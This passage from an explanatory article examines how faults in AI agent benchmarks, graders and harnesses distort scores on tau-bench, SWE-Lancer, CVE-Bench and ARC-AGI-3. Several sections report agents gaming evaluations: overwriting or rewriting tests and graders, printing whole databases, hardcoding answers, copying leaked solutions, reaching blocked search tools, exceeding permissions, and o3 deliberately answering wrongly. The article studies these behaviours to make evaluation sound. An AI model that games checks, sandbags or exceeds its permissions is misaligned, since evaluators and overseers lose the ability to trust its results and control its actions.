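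A smaller loophole affects tasks where the agent has to report something from the database. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader only checks whether the agent's messages contain the right text, so an agent that prints the entire database passes.

### The checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building benchmarks.

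Ten of the checks concern the task. Designers should specify the versions of tools, make sure outside services are available, remove anything left over from the previous task, prevent the agent from accessing the answers, and freeze the environment at release. They should also write a program that completes each task, to prove that a solution exists. If agents keep failing easy tasks in trial runs, those tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on the hard ones, they may have found a shortcut.

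The checks on the grader depend on how it works. A grader that searches for text should accept different wordings, handle negation correctly and not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. One that compares databases should accept every correct final state and check records that the agent had no reason to change. A benchmark that uses a model as a judge needs evidence that the model's judgments agree with people's. The remaining checks cover reporting, including whether the designers disclose known faults and compare agents with simple baselines, such as an agent that does nothing, which takes almost no effort to run.

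Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their graders, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The team also measured the effects of some faults, since the counts give little idea of how much they matter.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can replace the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
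| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores for correct code about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts an empty reply where the answer is "N/A" | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser | One agent's score on those 46 tasks 28 points too low |

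SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP file. But anyone can list its file names and overwrite the files without the password, so an agent could replace a test with one that always passes.

In the table, the figures for SWE-Lancer (100%) and tau-bench (38%) are scores an agent could get by exploiting each benchmark's fault. They don't show that any published score was wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from checking real agents' results, so they are better evidence that faults distorted actual scores.

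Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the agent guesses a secret in the database and adds a command that makes the database pause if the guess is right, so a slow reply confirms the guess. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, but a command can appear there without running. Agents could therefore pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in a query, which overstated their performance by 32.5 points.

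A different fault was discovered because agents always passed one type of attack. They were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. Blocking this direct access lowered their success rates by 10%.

### Reading the agents' logs

A checklist helps with faults that a designer can anticipate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend also reading the agents' logs, including their instructions, tool calls, any visible reasoning and the grader's decision. They tried this on tau-bench's airline tasks with 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

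The researchers began with two warning signs: tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write a step-by-step procedure for a model judge. The judge reads a failed attempt and checks whether the agent followed the policy and did what the customer wanted. If the agent did both, the judge looks for a fault in the task that would explain the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the procedure, and the researchers then checked all 50 tasks themselves and found faults in 25.

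| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer breaks the airline's policy | 9 | It cancels a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grader has an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

Removing these tasks raised the 13 models' average pass^5 (the chance of passing a task five times out of five) from 20.8% to 40.0%. On the original 50 tasks, an agent that did nothing would have had a pass^5 of 38%, well above the models' 20.8%, because it passes the same tasks every time.

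Removing the 25 faulty tasks from a set of 50 raised the agents' score from 20.8% to 40.0%, and Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the faulty tasks had hidden about half of the agents' ability. But the number of tasks passed barely changed, from the equivalent of 10.4 to 10. The agents hardly ever passed a faulty task five times in a row, so removing half the tasks was bound to roughly double the score. The 40% is a fairer estimate of how reliable the agents are on sound tasks. It doesn't show how they would do on repaired versions of the other 25, which nobody tested.

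The search also could not find tasks that are too easy to pass, because it started from tasks that agents rarely passed and the judge's procedure considers only failed attempts. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. The right response to many of these is probably to leave the database unchanged. If so, the cleaned-up set still rewards agents for doing nothing.

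Human reviewers disagreed about some of the faults. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and rejected 24. Both teams rejected 20 tasks, and 9 more were rejected by only one team. The model judges were stricter. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, more than two thirds of the benchmark, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 that they considered sound.

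Logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but in the 13 tasks with a pushy customer, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, although 13 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

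The same model can get very different scores on a benchmark depending on the harness, even when the tasks and grader are sound. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, confirmed that score in September 2026 and published a second score of 62.7%. It ran the model itself for both scores, using two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort.

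| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two published scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both harnesses run at maximum effort. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter than it ever did in the standard harness.

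The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When a game gets long, the adapter replaces the older part of the history with a summary ("compaction").

OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth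 of the output tokens.

A harness that keeps deleting what a model has learned can also mislead people who read the logs. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers went through 160 replays of two models that had scored below 1%, looking for the causes in the models' reasoning. OpenAI's staff then read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and at first got the same impression, that the model was not very capable. But a log of a model puzzling over the same game again and again could come from either a model that can't learn or a harness that deletes what it learns.

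### Which score belongs to the model

The argument for the 62.7% score is that every model gets the same simple interface, so one company's special features can't explain a difference between two models. If each company chooses its own settings, the comparison is partly between engineering teams. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

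The argument for the 99.9% figure is that OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning available to them in its products. A harness that removes it affects some models more than others, even though it treats them all the same way. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He admits that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but considers it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

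Astra's 99.9% score seems the better guide to what a developer can get from the model, particularly as that run cost about $7,300 less than the one that scored 62.7%. The lower score also reflects a decision about what to delete, so it isn't a purer measurement of the model. It is more useful for comparing Astra with another model in the same harness, though the harness may suit one of them better.

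Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a common error. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still eight times as high as Sol. The Decoder makes a similar error when it puts Sol's 38.3% on the public games ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, an official result on the private games. In the standard harness, Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the private ones (7.8%).

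Companies can also choose the most flattering of several runs. TNW reports that an advance draft of OpenAI's announcement, sent to journalists, gave Astra's score as 98.6%. This matches the run at maximum effort, while the published figure matches the run at high effort. The choice made little difference because all six runs in the Provider Adapter were close to the maximum score, but in the standard harness, the best run was 45 points above the worst.

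The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 is slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC Prize's results page. But Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard harness, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

### How far a harness can move a score

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter changes only what the model remembers. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, by contrast, Rodionov (2026) ran the agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it could save files and write programs to analyse the game. Rodionov then varied the agent's instructions and the controls around it.

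In the basic version, the prompt tells the agent to continue until it has finished. In the second, the prompt tells the agent to stop and report whenever it is unsure, but nobody reads the report, and a script reminds the agent of its goal and has it continue. The third version adds a script that restarts the game after a loss, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to restart. The last version is an agent that Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3, which has records organised by level and a written description of how the game works, but receives no extra facts about the rules.

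| Version | GPT-5.5, high effort | Cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue until finished | 27.6% | 9.4 | 89.6% | 15.3 |
| Stop and report when unsure | 34.9% | 14.2 | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| Stop and report, with scripted restarts | 45.9% | 42.2 | 93.3% | 18.9 |
| Designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2% | 64.1 | 97.9% | 26.3 |

(Costs are in millions of tokens, weighted to reflect typical prices.)

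The specialised design nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score but added only 8.3 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sol had only 10.4 points left to gain, so its smaller improvement doesn't show that harnesses matter less for stronger models. Cost rose along with the score for both models, so some of the improvement may come from more reasoning rather than better-organised reasoning, and Rodionov's experiments don't separate the two.

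OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on these same 25 public games, so the model has scored 13.3%, 38.3%, 89.6% and 97.9% on the same set. Other conditions also differed, since Rodionov's agents also received images of the screen and could take up to 1,500 actions per level. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 means very little without a description of the harness.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores were less sensitive to the instruction to stop and report, which changed them by between −1.5 and +2.3 points, with no consistent direction.

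*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and put seven benchmarks into one harness. It kept each benchmark's rules for success but replaced its prompts, tool formats and control software. The table compares some of the originally reported scores with the new ones.

| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
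| Tau-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| Tau-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| Tau-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 44.0% |
| Tau-bench, airline | GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 38.0% |
| Tau2-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

On the retail tasks, GPT-3.5 went from 41 points behind GPT-4o to 27 points ahead. After reading some of the attempts, Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 wrote short calls that the harness could run immediately, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its calls or broke the expected format. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5 improved largely because the shared harness accepts structured tool calls, whereas the original harness had to extract commands from ordinary text and often failed to.

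A shared harness makes the test conditions explicit, but those conditions can still favor some models. 28.7% seems unlikely to be a better measure of GPT-4o's customer service than 61.2%. The limit on episode length may also have affected some models more than others. The paper gives the limit as 20 steps, but that description must be incomplete, because DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 steps on the telecom tasks.

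Standardising the harness also does not fix faults in the tasks and graders. GPT-3.5's new airline score of 38.0% is the same as that of an agent that does nothing. GPT-3.5 did take actions, so it presumably passed a different mix of tasks, but the score alone isn't evidence that it was more useful than the inactive agent.

### Known answers and wrong tests

A model may have seen a benchmark's problems and solutions in its training data, which researchers call contamination. An agent with internet access can also find them during the episode. Kirgis and colleagues collected several cases. Web-browsing agents came across the benchmark's dataset on a public site, recognised it as a test for AI systems and copied the answers. Agents working on security puzzles found published solutions. On SWE-bench, where the agent has to fix a bug in a real project, some agents found code from after the bug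 was fixed in the project's version history.

These routes are hard to close off. Rodionov blocked most internet access, switched off Codex's search tool and replaced the names of the games with random ones. But a second search tool remained available through another part of Codex, and agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 attempts. Rodionov found this in the logs and discarded every full set of results that included any of those 15 attempts.

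OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to the page on the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group. Some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in models' training data (contamination), and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the two faults may partly cancel out. But together they can also favor memory over skill. If a test accepts only code that resembles the project's original fix, a model that remembers that fix will pass, while a model that works out a different and equally good one will fail.

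Tests can also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with an incorrect repair. Models near the top of a leaderboard often have similar scores, so these errors were enough to make about 24% of the top 50 positions wrong.

### Cheating on a task

An agent that finds an answer online may just be using the tools it has. Some agents go further and interfere with the test, for instance by rewriting the grader's code to report success. Others write a program that prints the expected answers without calculating them.

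Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark's purpose is to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, so success through an unexpected shortcut can be misleading even if finding the shortcut took skill. An agent that copied a fix from a project's future history has shown some resourcefulness, but the method is useless for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Models can differ a lot in how often they exceed their permissions. OpenAI tests for this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in products, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

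These rates can't be used to adjust scores on other benchmarks, where the opportunities to cheat are different. Cheating barely inflates an agent's score if it happens mostly in attempts that fail anyway, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting it separately for passes and failures.

Even when evaluators detect every case of cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts, 15 of them by cheating. Counting those 15 as failures gives a score of 45%. Leaving them out gives 45 out of 85, or 53%. The lower score is fairer if the agent cheated only when it couldn't succeed honestly, and the higher score is fairer if it could often have succeeded honestly but took the easier route.

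Agents can also score below their ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing well on physics questions would count against it, so it should deliberately answer incorrectly. Models sometimes refuse tasks, especially in computer security, and a grader that records only passes and failures doesn't distinguish a refusal from a lack of skill.

### Retiring a suite

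Even a sound benchmark gets less reliable with age. The OSWorld tasks broke because websites changed, and more than half of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another web benchmark, changed in some way within a year. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to freeze the environment for this reason. *UniACE* has an offline mode that replaces live pages with saved copies. Freezing makes a benchmark less realistic, because an agent on the real web has to cope with pages that change.

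Popular benchmarks also become too easy. Once the best agents pass nearly everything, the tasks they still fail are more likely to be faulty, and small differences between agents may reflect which ones happen to match errors in the answer key. If 5% of a suite's tests reject every correct solution except the original one, an agent that solves the tasks itself can't score much above 95%, so a score of 99% would suggest that it had seen the answers.

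Designers usually respond with harder tasks and keep more of them private. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, made both changes in a new version of its index released soon after GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize is also developing ARC-AGI-4, a successor to its games. Faisal reports that it is due in early 2027.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 is ready to retire depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter, it no longer separates the leading models, but the best score in the standard harness is still 81.2%. In a separate competition for programs that run without internet access, the winning team scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.
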